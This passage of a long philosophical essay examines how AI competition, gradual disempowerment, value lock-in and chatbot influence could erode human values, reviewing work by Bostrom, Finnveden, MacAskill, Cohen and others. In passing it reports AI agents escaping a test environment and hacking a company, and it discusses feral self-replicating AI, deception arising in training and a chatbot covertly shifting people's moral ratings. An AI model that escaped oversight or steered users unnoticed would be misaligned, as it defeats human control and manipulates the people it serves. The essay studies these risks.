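Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets the three conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs have more puppies than others, yet breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs. The outcome depends on whether people choose which animals reproduce. Animals that look after themselves tend to leave more offspring in the wild, but breeders can refuse to breed from a dog that bites. Developers and customers still choose which AI systems to copy, so Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect that these systems will evolve to be selfish.

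They add that AI development differs from biological evolution in other ways. Engineers borrow ideas from competitors, so an AI system can inherit features from many sources at once. Engineers can also replace a whole design instead of waiting for small changes to accumulate.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army might select AI weapons for being lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources.

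In their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such an outcome may be closer than Boudry and Friederich suppose. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to a press release from HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, their main recommendation is that human control over AI reproduction be centralised, "absolute and complete".

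Boudry answered them in a published comment. He says today's systems have no stake in their own survival, and that a language model that seems to deceive people is imitating deception with nothing to gain from it. Müller and colleagues replied that deception already emerges from training, and that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour because they will not understand their inner workings. Boudry grants this but points out that dog breeders got the dogs they wanted for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves.

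In July 2026, a group of AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One of Boudry's readers, objecting to his argument, cited this as evidence that the line between domesticated and feral AI had already collapsed. By Boudry and Friederich's definition it had not, since escaping from a test is different from controlling which models come next. But developers, like animal breeders, need to know what their AI systems are doing, and the incident makes it harder to assume that they always will.

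Much of Hendrycks's scenario would remain plausible even if Boudry and Friederich were entirely right. Companies could still stop checking their agents because their rivals had stopped, and people would then lose influence even if the agents were perfectly obedient.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, focus on this kind of loss. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to run them. An employer pays workers because it needs their labour. A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and it has to worry that they might strike or rebel. A song spreads only if people like it enough to sing it.

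If AI does the work, these incentives weaken. Companies can sell to other companies run by AI, governments can tax machines and use them to police citizens, and AI systems can write most of the songs and stories. Each change also makes the others easier. A company with no employees can lobby for laws that favour such companies, and songs and stories written largely by AI might persuade people that this is normal. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, and even human extinction, while every AI system does what its owner asks.

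In the fishing town, the harbour company would replace its crews, the school would close because nobody needed trained workers, and the council would follow the advice of a system better informed than any councillor. Everyone in the town might regret this, including the owner of the harbour company, who would have lost her business to a competitor if she had kept the crews.

A common reply is that people could keep their power by owning the machines. They could hold shares in the whole economy, or their governments could tax AI and pay everyone an income. An AI adviser loyal to its user could also help her defend her interests. But the payments would continue only as long as the institutions making them had a reason to do so, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that reason to disappear. The disagreement is therefore about whether laws and property rights can protect people who have no other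 bargaining power. Pensioners and children have such protection now, but the people who run their societies have a reason to maintain it, because they expect to grow old and they love their children.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply published on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that everyone could lose power even if AI systems did what people wanted. It estimates that this is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe in which a few people seize power or AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The figure is a guess, and either of those catastrophes could also destroy much of the human heritage. The reply also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-designed AI might give them more effective control over their circumstances than they have now.

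Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that in accounts of gradual disempowerment, every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In the past, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and sometimes changed their course. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects the prospect of powerful AI to cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, a break in social life that he calls a "social singularity".

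Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unnoticed decline less plausible, but it does not show that opposition would succeed. He expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, and a country where protesters won might then fall behind one where they lost. Conflict can also speed up a technology. In his own example, the success of the atomic bomb led governments to spend far more on military research. Opposition would protect human influence only if it restrained the main competitors at about the same time.

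### Taxes, subsidies and a conservation fund

The simplest remedy would be to prevent ruthless competitors from coming into existence. Uploads could use error-correcting codes to copy themselves exactly. Bostrom thinks this would help but would never be enough, because exact copies could still change later by swapping modules or by learning. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure for more power, and there is no decent way to remove them from the population. Stopping all such changes would require a society that banned experiments and never reorganised itself, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

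Bostrom prefers to change what competition rewards. A government could ban the outsourcing of mental functions, but a ban would also remove the benefits of outsourcing. A tax would allow it where it was most useful, and the revenue could subsidise minds that still did their own thinking and enjoyed their lives. Bostrom has no objection to other kinds of agent as long as they leave room for eudaemonic ones. Robots without feelings might produce so much that everyone gained.

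In the growth example, a modest tax would be enough to keep the eudaemonic agents at 99 per cent of all wealth. Each year the government would take 0.99 per cent of the rivals' wealth and give it to the eudaemonic agents, so that both groups grew by 2.01 per cent. If the government waited until the two groups were equally rich, the tax would need to be only 0.5 per cent a year, but the government would be taxing agents as powerful as those it was trying to protect.

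Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents could pay for their own survival. One obstacle is that their continued existence is a public good, meaning that everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they have contributed. Suppose a million people want love and music to exist in ten thousand years. Each knows that their contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. A eudaemonics conservation fund, to which everyone had to contribute, would solve this problem.

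The fund would face the same choice as the agents it protected. If it earned 3 per cent and spent 1 per cent on music, its share of the world's wealth would shrink as in the table, even though it could pay for more music every year. That would satisfy people who wanted a tradition to survive, but not those who wanted it to remain widespread. The fund would also need trustees whose values did not drift, and a government strong enough to stop others from taking its money.

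### Could unaltered people keep a place of their own?

Altered and unaltered people might live side by side if the unaltered had territory that others agreed to leave alone. Bernal's human zoo is one version. In a fairer version, the inhabitants would know where they were and be free to leave.

The fishing town's residents would probably not be able to live by selling their work. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, but it does not guarantee the weaker side enough to live on. An hour of human labour might earn less than the cost of feeding a person for that hour. The residents could instead live on what they owned. If the town held the rights to its bay and rented a small part of it to the outside economy for cooling computers, the rent might support everyone in comfort.

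The town's rights would depend on neighbours who no longer needed the town. As the outside economy grew, the bay would become more valuable to them, and the town's refusal to sell would cost them more each year. The townspeople could not force anyone to keep the agreement. They might still be safe if some altered people loved the place or had ancestors there, or if the law that protected the town also protected property that powerful people cared about.

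The town could also empty peacefully, as its children left for longer lives and sharper minds. A community with large families can survive many departures. The Hutterites in a study that Bostrom cites had nine children per woman, and at that rate the town would more than double each generation even if half its children left. But that growth would soon have to stop because the bay has a fixed size, and then even a modest rate of departure would shrink the town unless newcomers or returning emigrants replaced those who had left.

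This remedy would let part of the human heritage survive without stopping anyone else from changing. It would have little effect on most of the future, and it would last only as long as somebody with power wanted it to.

### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton would work

All these remedies need someone to enforce them. Suppose a country adopts the tax described above and grows by 2.01 per cent a year, while a neighbour with one ninety-ninth of its wealth has no such tax and grows by 3 per cent. The neighbour catches up in about 464 years, so the tax has only moved the contest from individuals to countries. If the first country's leaders foresaw this, they might repeal the tax and cut back on music at once.

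Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Because it would have no outside competitors, it could protect less productive ways of life. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of great powers. It could even be a moral code that everyone followed and that included a way to enforce itself. A singleton might enforce only a few basic laws and leave everything else alone.

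Almost any arrangement that reliably restrained every important competitor would count as a singleton, including a treaty that all the great powers kept. But Bostrom's argument rules out protection by one country acting alone if competition is fierce and endless. If Shulman is right that keeping one's values is almost no competitive disadvantage and that the race for territory has a limit, eudaemonic agents could compete successfully without a singleton. They could also survive with a shrinking share if defending territory were much easier than taking it.

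Competition could continue inside a singleton, among its officials or the AI systems that carried out its orders, and those best at gaining influence might not care about the purpose for which others had created the singleton. It would also have to govern settlers many light years away. Bostrom suggests sending only settlers with a built-in desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on, and delaying large-scale settlement until this can be done reliably.

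Sotala doubts that any such plan will work and expects humanity to vanish eventually. Bostrom is more hopeful, partly because political units have tended to grow larger through history, but he leaves open whether anyone should try to create a singleton now. A world power strong enough to protect love and play forever could also become an oppressive regime that nobody could remove.

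## Would fixing values in advance prevent the loss or cause it?

A world power can protect love and play only as long as that remains one of its goals. Few governments have kept a single purpose for even a few centuries, because officials die and their successors want other things. AGI might change this. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that it would let people build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Such an institution could preserve a fishing town's feast days long after the sea had covered the town, but it could also keep acting on a dictator's grudges long after his death.

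Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say global value lock-in has occurred when powerful actors could once have ended up with any of many different values, but all powerful actors now hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. A permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. A shorter one also counts if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

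This definition depends on what is likely to change rather than on what people are able to change. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. That description is hard to apply to beings designed to dislike change, because they might be able to change things but never want to. But Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his first idea of a good society from a people who have thought for so long that new arguments seldom move them, though they still listen.

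### Five pictures of the far future

Finnveden and colleagues compare five views of what will happen to intelligent life:

- **A.** Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- **B.** Competition will drive intelligent life to spread through space and evolve towards maximum reproduction.
- **C.** Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
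- **D.** Nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the next thousand years.
- **E.** People can make many features of society last for millions or trillions of years, but in many different forms, so early events decide which form lasts.

On views A, B and C, the outcome is more or less settled already. (B is close to the future that Bostrom and Sotala fear.) On view D, it will never be settled. On view E, it isn't settled yet but could be fairly soon, so it matters a great deal which values people fix, and when.

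The case for E consists of three claims, all of which assume AGI. People could store detailed descriptions of their values without losing any information. They could build AI-run institutions that pursued those values competently and faithfully. And if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that all this is feasible but say little about whether anyone would do it. They also accept that events might still tend toward A, B or C.

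### How an institution could keep its values

If the great powers agreed to protect the fishing town's feast days for ever, they would first have to record what a feast day is. A written rule would soon fail to cover new cases, and nobody could ask its writers about them, just as nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind could answer new questions, whether it was an emulation of the woman who sang her grandmother's songs or an AI system that had discussed hundreds of borderline cases with her. If uploads later wanted to know whether a feast lasting a thousandth of a second counted, the institution enforcing the agreement could start up the stored mind, explain the situation and ask.

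Next, the institution would have to prevent copying errors. If it keeps many copies of a file and compares them, it can correct random damage unless most of the copies are damaged in the same place. The chance of that falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Error-correcting codes give the same protection with less storage. If the copies were kept on several continents, an earthquake that destroyed one would leave the others intact.

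Even if values are stored perfectly, the AI systems that act for the institution can drift from them, because they have to learn about a changing world. In humans, values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so learning can alter them. If AI systems are similar, the institution could often reset them to a thoroughly tested state. For jobs that need long experience, such as engineering research, copies that had learned less could check each new design before anyone used it.

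The institution would also have to survive attacks and disasters. An asteroid that darkened the sky for years would not stop AI systems that ran on nuclear power. An institution with overwhelming military strength could prevent anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space beyond its reach. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that it would have enough resources for an AI system to watch every person constantly, though they doubt that it would need to. They name alien civilisations as the main exception, because these might already be stronger than the institution at first contact.

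The scheme fails if engineers cannot make AI systems pursue the goals they intend, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. If the problem proves too hard, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge, and such systems would be unlikely to preserve traditions like the feast days.

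There is also a moral objection if the stored woman is conscious, because the institution would wake her for every dispute and then erase everything she had experienced since the last reset. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that treating human minds this way would raise severe ethical problems.

### Eleven copies and a vote

For important decisions, the institution could start several copies of the stored mind and follow the majority. Suppose it uses 11 copies, and each has a one in ten chance of drifting while it learns the facts of the case. If the copies drift independently, the chance that *k* of them drift is C(11, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(11−*k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies from 11. Adding the results for six or more copies gives about a 3 in 10,000 chance that a majority drifts. Even then, the vote might be right, because the drifted copies could disagree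 with one another.

The vote is much less reliable if something can affect every copy at once. The copies have the same memories and weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one may well mislead all of them. If such a shared cause shifts every copy in 5 per cent of votes, the vote fails at least 5 per cent of the time, whether there are 11 copies or 1,001. The chance of at least one failure would then reach one half after 14 votes, compared with more than 2,300 if the 11 copies only drifted independently.

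Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority votes among copies only against drift that is effectively random. To reduce shared errors, they suggest giving each copy a different summary of the case, with the arguments in a different order. If the copies then disagree, something that should be irrelevant has influenced them. A second check is to explain the decision to a copy that has learned less and see whether it objects that someone broke a rule it never wanted broken.

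These checks can confuse learning with drift. Suppose the stored woman believes that only people born in the town may join the feast. After hearing from the families this excludes, ten of the 11 copies change their minds, and a copy that has not heard from them is appalled. The institution has to decide whether the ten have learned something or lost something. An institution determined to prevent drift can stop its systems from hearing such arguments, or even halt philosophy and technology everywhere. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years partly because complete stagnation would be enough to achieve it. But arguing about how to live is also part of humanity's heritage, and a stagnant society would have to give it up.

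### MacAskill's mechanisms

The philosopher William MacAskill describes how values could persist even without an institution of this kind. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he observes that death has always limited how long anyone could impose their values. He imagines Stalin, in the 1950s, uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. Longer biological lives could have a similar but milder effect, because whoever held power when ageing ended might still hold it thousands of years later.

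People who die could still pass on their values exactly if they designed their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences are chosen by their makers, and he thinks parents will probably be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator with this power could make his citizens sincerely love him, so he would not need secret police. A free society might do something similar with good intentions. If moral progress depends on young people judging old customs afresh, it would end if parents gave every child the approved opinions.

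People could also change themselves to fix their beliefs in place. MacAskill's example is a religious zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his faith, whatever the evidence. Others might do the same under social pressure, to prove that they could never hold a view their neighbours hated. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that AI might let two countries make a treaty that would still bind them after both regretted it.

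Locking in values doesn't have to work perfectly at the start. A world government could make itself secure for 10 years and use that time to find a way to stay secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods would last more than a million years, but a government with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period would have only about a 17 per cent chance of surviving all 17. For the method to work, the government must also become safer with each period. If its chance of failure started at 10 per cent and halved each time, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

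### Could anything stay the same for so long?

History gives good reason to doubt that values fixed in advance would last a million years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. The Catholic Church has lasted nearly two thousand years, but its teachings have changed, and a million years is 500 times as long.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that the main causes of past change could disappear. Foreign armies destroyed many states, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Rulers fell when their soldiers deserted them, but AI soldiers might never desert. New technology also changed what people valued. Farming, for example, probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. That influence would end at technological maturity, when nearly every possible technology had been discovered. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel,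 which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest.

The effect of ending ageing is harder to estimate. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the death of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, rulers who didn't age would still usually lose power for other reasons, and the Stalin in MacAskill's scenario would depend more on his loyal copies than on his long life.

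These replies show that past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI, but new causes of change remain possible. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out every possible source of drift, and nobody can test an institution for a million years. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. The first steps may be the hardest, because rival powers with different values would have to agree on which values to fix while each could still refuse.

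### Four possible outcomes

For the human heritage, lock-in could turn out in three ways, and a fourth possibility is that it never happens.

| Outcome | What lasts | Can later people correct it? | In the fishing town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heritage preserved | The most important inherited values | Yes, within limits | Families keep the feast days and write new songs for them |
| Heritage frozen with its errors | Everything people valued at the time, including their mistakes | No | Families repeat every rite exactly and still turn outsiders away |
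| Drift, then lock-in of something alien | Whatever had replaced the old values | No | Nobody cares about the songs, and nobody ever will |
| Lasting openness | Nothing for certain | Yes | The songs may die out in one century and return in another |

People who fix values in advance would probably intend to prevent the loss, but they might cause it, because they would not recognise their own mistakes. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have made some liberal values last an extremely long time by writing them into a constitution. He says this would happen if the United States won the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforced institutions based on those values. But the same constitution prohibited Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and ruled out any earlier amendment to that clause. The founders could fix that rule for only 20 years, but could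 have made it permanent with the technology MacAskill describes.

Openness would also be hard to maintain. If any group could lock in its values, an open society would have to stop every group from doing so, forever. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think some stability may be needed to keep bad values from becoming permanent. They suggest an institution that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

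### Drift first, lock-in afterwards

Values can drift for generations and then be locked in. At the rate of loss in the earlier example, about a third of the original values are left after ten generations. An institution that fixed everyone's values at that point would preserve that third but prevent anyone from recovering the rest.

Drift does not make people any less willing to fix their values. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their present goals applies to any goals. The descendants in the invented family would therefore have as much reason to protect their strange new concerns as their ancestors had to protect the songs, and they would have better tools for doing so.

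The longer society stays open, the more chances there are for lock-in. If the chance were fixed at one in a thousand each year, the probability that lock-in had happened would be 63 per cent after a thousand years and more than 99 per cent after five thousand. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if the yearly chance instead fell close to zero and stayed there, society would already have stabilised to some extent.

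Lock-in might even happen without anyone planning it. Finnveden and colleagues think values could settle by default once technology had stopped changing, people no longer died, AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, and no set of values gave its holders a competitive advantage. Shulman used this last condition to argue that happy civilisations could keep up with ruthless ones. Unplanned lock-in would protect whatever values people held by then, even if they had already drifted a long way.

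### Lewis on the last generation to inherit

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, thought that the power to shape later generations would end the human inheritance even if nobody intended it to. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Contraception, for example, gives the living power over who will be born. Each generation uses such power to shape the next and to free itself from the last. If one generation could completely determine what its descendants were like, it would rule everyone who came later. Its descendants might have wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors, who would have already decided how the machines would be used.

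Lewis calls the few people who would hold this power the Conditioners. Teachers had always passed on values they believed they had to follow themselves. He calls these values the Tao, and an appendix to his book collects examples from many civilisations, such as duties to parents and a ban on murder. The Conditioners would instead choose which values to produce in other people. Lewis thinks they could not use the Tao to choose, because they would see it as just another product they could make or leave out. They would have only their own impulses to guide them. Since those impulses come from heredity, digestion and chance, he concludes that nature would control the Conditioners, even though they believed they had conquered it.

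Lewis claims that people who can choose whether to pass on a value no longer feel bound by it. This is doubtful, because a mother who knows that she could raise her son to be cruel, and raises him to be kind, is still guided by morality. The Conditioners might likewise pass on the old songs because they love them. But the rest of Lewis's argument would still hold. However kind the Conditioners were, their descendants would have values that somebody had chosen for them, and could not reject those values as earlier generations could. MacAskill has a similar worry about designed beings, although he wants moral progress to continue, whereas Lewis wanted to defend an old moral tradition.

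### Are language models already narrowing beliefs?

Current AI systems cannot enforce anyone's values for a million years, but hundreds of millions of people consult a few similar models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could narrow what people believe. For example, a man tells a chatbot that he thinks a new tax will fail. Developers train the next version partly on such conversations, which makes it slightly more likely to agree with him. He takes its agreement as independent support and becomes more confident, although it partly reflects his own opinion.

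Their mathematical model has one AI system and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI system gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI system's opinion a weight of λ₂. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the opinions reinforce themselves and the group never settles on the truth. With a hundred people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Real people may give less weight to an opinion from a larger crowd, and they can check facts elsewhere. The model also assumes that there is a true answer, and there may not be one for values.

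Qiu and colleagues then looked for the effect in about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when new versions of the models came into use, but the researchers don't know why and call their evidence preliminary.

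Experiments with people have also given mixed results. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) had participants pass statements about the health risks of red meat around a grid of 25 positions for eight rounds. The final spread of opinion was 0.45 in a group of humans and 0.20 in a mixed group of humans and AI agents. In the mixed group, the statements denying the risks had disappeared. But these figures come from a single run of each group. Participants were also asked to choose and rewrite statements that the group would agree with, so the result may not show what anyone believed.

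A much larger experiment, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), found no narrowing of opinion. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models. Most discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their opinions became slightly more spread out, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of daily use.

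Other results depend on what researchers measure. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language (2026)* reports that when people relied heavily on AI to write about whether money leads to happiness, the proportion of essays that took no side rose by 68.9 per cent. Those essays may not reflect what people believed. In the fact-checking task of *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs (2025)*, people's views moved towards the extremes after they read an AI system's answer.

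There is better evidence that a chatbot can steer moral judgments when somebody instructs it to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones. Among the 26 people who had given some low ratings, the average for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more convincing than one that talked about something else, so they probably did not notice its influence. Extreme ratings often move towards the middle when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues say that their checks ruled out this explanation.

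A personal assistant might have the opposite effect and hold each user where they are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which every person has an assistant that learns their values gradually and pulls them back towards its picture of them. Suppose the assistant closes 1 per cent of the gap between that picture and the user's current values each day. If a woman suddenly stopped caring about her career and never wavered, her assistant would take 69 days to get halfway to her new outlook, and would encourage her old ambitions in the meantime. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such assistants could leave whole groups with values that no longer suit their circumstances. The model uses no data from real people, but it shows that an assistant could do harm by continuing to promote what its user used to want.

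### Ord's long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a way to avoid both drifting and fixing values too early. He suggests that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, thinking about what kind of future would be best. He calls this second period the long reflection. Ordinary life would go on, and most people would not need to become philosophers. The fishing town could keep its feast days before anyone had decided whether they should last for ever. Humanity would not have to settle every question, but it would need to be confident about the broad direction before doing anything it could not undo.

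The plan needs someone to prevent irreversible steps while the discussion continues. If one country started settling other stars or redesigning its citizens, the rest could not simply wait. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only a powerful world government could hold back change for so long. Such a government might not want the reflection to end, because it would then lose its reason to exist. It would also need much of the technology that it could use to lock in its own preferences.

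Values could drift during the reflection too, since three hundred years is about ten generations. Some of that change might be what the reflection was meant to produce. To tell whether a change was, people would need a record of what earlier generations cared about and why, and a way to hear their objections. Even then, people who started from different values might never agree. If they didn't, they would have to compromise, divide the future between them or keep talking.

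It also matters who takes part. Finnveden and colleagues note that a small group in power could go through the same process, becoming surer of its values over hundreds of years and less likely to depart from them. Even if everyone took part, they would probably rely on AI advisers to explain the arguments. If those advisers were as persuasive and as hard to notice as the chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment, whoever trained them could influence the conclusion without taking part.

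## Would it be a loss?

Participants in Ord's long reflection would have to decide whether losing the human heritage would be bad. That heritage includes cruelty and envy as well as songs and friendship, and humanity's successors might lead better lives. Some philosophers think better lives would justify the loss, while others would rather keep what exists.

### Keeping something because it exists

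The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He gives two main reasons. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for the beauty or happiness it contains. They can also value it for its relation to them, as a woman might keep her wedding dress when she could have a finer one.

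*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first reason with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material and could later destroy it to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen's view implies that Michelangelo should leave *David* alone, because the exchange would treat the statue as a mere container for beauty. Cohen allows that a large enough improvement could justify the loss, but thinks people should still regret what they destroyed.

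Cohen thought much the same about human beings. He imagined a man who gradually replaces the defective parts of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called this "a ghastly scenario". He also considered a genetic change that would eliminate envy. He would not want to remove every bad human trait, partly because these traits are part of what makes humans the particular creatures they are. Defenders of human nature often struggle to explain why the results of blind evolution deserve protection. Cohen doesn't need to explain this, because on his view human nature needs no special merit, and people would have had reason to keep a different nature if evolution had produced one.

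Pugh and colleagues doubt that existence matters as much as Cohen thinks. Suppose Michelangelo has enough material for both statues, finishes *Eve*, and immediately thinks of something better to make from the same material. Destroying the new *Eve* seems much less serious than destroying *David*, although both exist and both are beautiful. The difference is that *David* has centuries of history with the people who admire it. Similarly, a feast that the fishing town has kept for three hundred years seems to deserve more protection than one the council invented last summer. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who only want the most valuable outcome can often reach the same conclusion by counting historical significance as a kind of value.

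*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) offers another explanation: people become attached to the things in their lives and find it painful to lose them. If pain were the only reason to keep things, there would be little reason to resist gradual drift. By the time the invented family stopped playing the grandmother's songs, nobody was attached to them, so nobody suffered. Nobody wants to swap their loved ones for better relationships with strangers, but an even more sceptical post on Philosophy, Etc. (2008) suggests this may show only that love distorts people's preferences, even if the distortion is fortunate.

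Even if Cohen is right, his argument permits considerable change. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity but not every detail, and nobody thinks electric light destroyed it. Pugh and colleagues describe a husband whose pathological envy is straining his marriage. If he takes a drug to reduce the envy, he gives up one existing thing to keep another that he values far more. They also note that future people do not exist yet, so they have no existing nature to conserve unless humanity as a whole counts as a thing. Cohen's argument therefore applies more clearly to the man replacing his own brain than to parents choosing new traits for their children.

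### Loyalty to humanity

At a birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. The word implies that this preference is a prejudice like racism. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already rejected the comparison in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought that there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank species by importance, and that humans can matter to one another without one.

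Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens coming to Earth, studying its inhabitants, and concluding with regret that things would never improve here until they removed human beings. A person might find no error in the aliens' reasoning and still refuse to help them, and Williams thought the remaining question would be which side that person was on.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander also imagines aliens, who send a fleet to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want to stop them, though they are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious. Alexander explains this by rights to life, liberty and property, which the aliens would violate. His explanation differs from Williams's in the case that matters most here, where successors replace humanity peacefully and with everyone's consent. Those successors would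 violate nobody's rights, but a person loyal to humanity could still object.

But loyalty doesn't determine who counts as human. Someone loyal to the fishing town might include its uploads, who grew up there, and exclude an AI system that had only read about it.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tries to draw this line in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He thinks humanness has moral worth apart from happiness, and proposes a "Shakespeare Test". A future passes if its inhabitants can still appreciate Shakespeare and his plays still reflect something of their lives. People who had abolished disease and settled the galaxy could pass. Hoel thinks a group mind would fail. He also has a second objection to it, based on a surgery for severe epilepsy. After surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, some patients seemed to have two separate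 streams of consciousness. Hoel infers that slowly connecting two people's brains might at some point merge two streams into one, so a global mind of the kind Bernal welcomed could amount to "the murder of billions".

Hoel also claims that nobody can make moral judgments about inhuman futures, because human ethics would no longer apply to them. This undermines his argument, since he makes a moral judgment when he calls those futures horrors. He would do better to rely on the worth of humanness alone. One of his readers denies that humanness is worth much. The reader argues that humans put their own families first and care too little about distant consequences, and that these inherited habits are wiping out other species and may bring down civilisation. On this view, becoming less human might be the best way to save humanity. Hoel accepts that a human future could include religious wars and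 even another holocaust, but he still prefers it to an inhuman one.

The biologist E. O. Wilson expected people to make the same choice. In *Consilience* (1998), he predicted that future generations would repair harmful genes but refuse to alter the emotions and inborn habits of mind that make them human. Without these, he thought, people would be little more than badly designed computers made of protein. Pew's survey results on brain chips fit his prediction. But Wilson was thinking of hereditary changes, which parents would have to choose deliberately, whereas the son in the invented family dulled his grief for a month because he had a deadline, without changing his genes.

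### How much depends on each value?

Yudkowsky is less concerned with keeping human nature intact than with successors inheriting most human values but not all of them. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that losing just one value could make the future nearly worthless. His main example is boredom. Minds that shared every human value except the wish for variety might find the single best experience and repeat it for the rest of time. Each moment would be excellent, but they would never discover anything, grow or experience anything different.

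The argument depends on how values combine. If the worth of the future is the sum of ten equal parts, one for each value, losing one leaves 90 per cent. But if its worth is the product of the ten, reducing any one to zero makes the future worthless. Yudkowsky thinks some values, though not all, behave like factors in a product. Humour may not be one of them, since a humourless future could still contain love and knowledge. If he is right, a civilisation that kept a third of its ancestors' values might be worth much more or much less to them than a third of what it would be worth if it had kept them all, depending on which third it kept.

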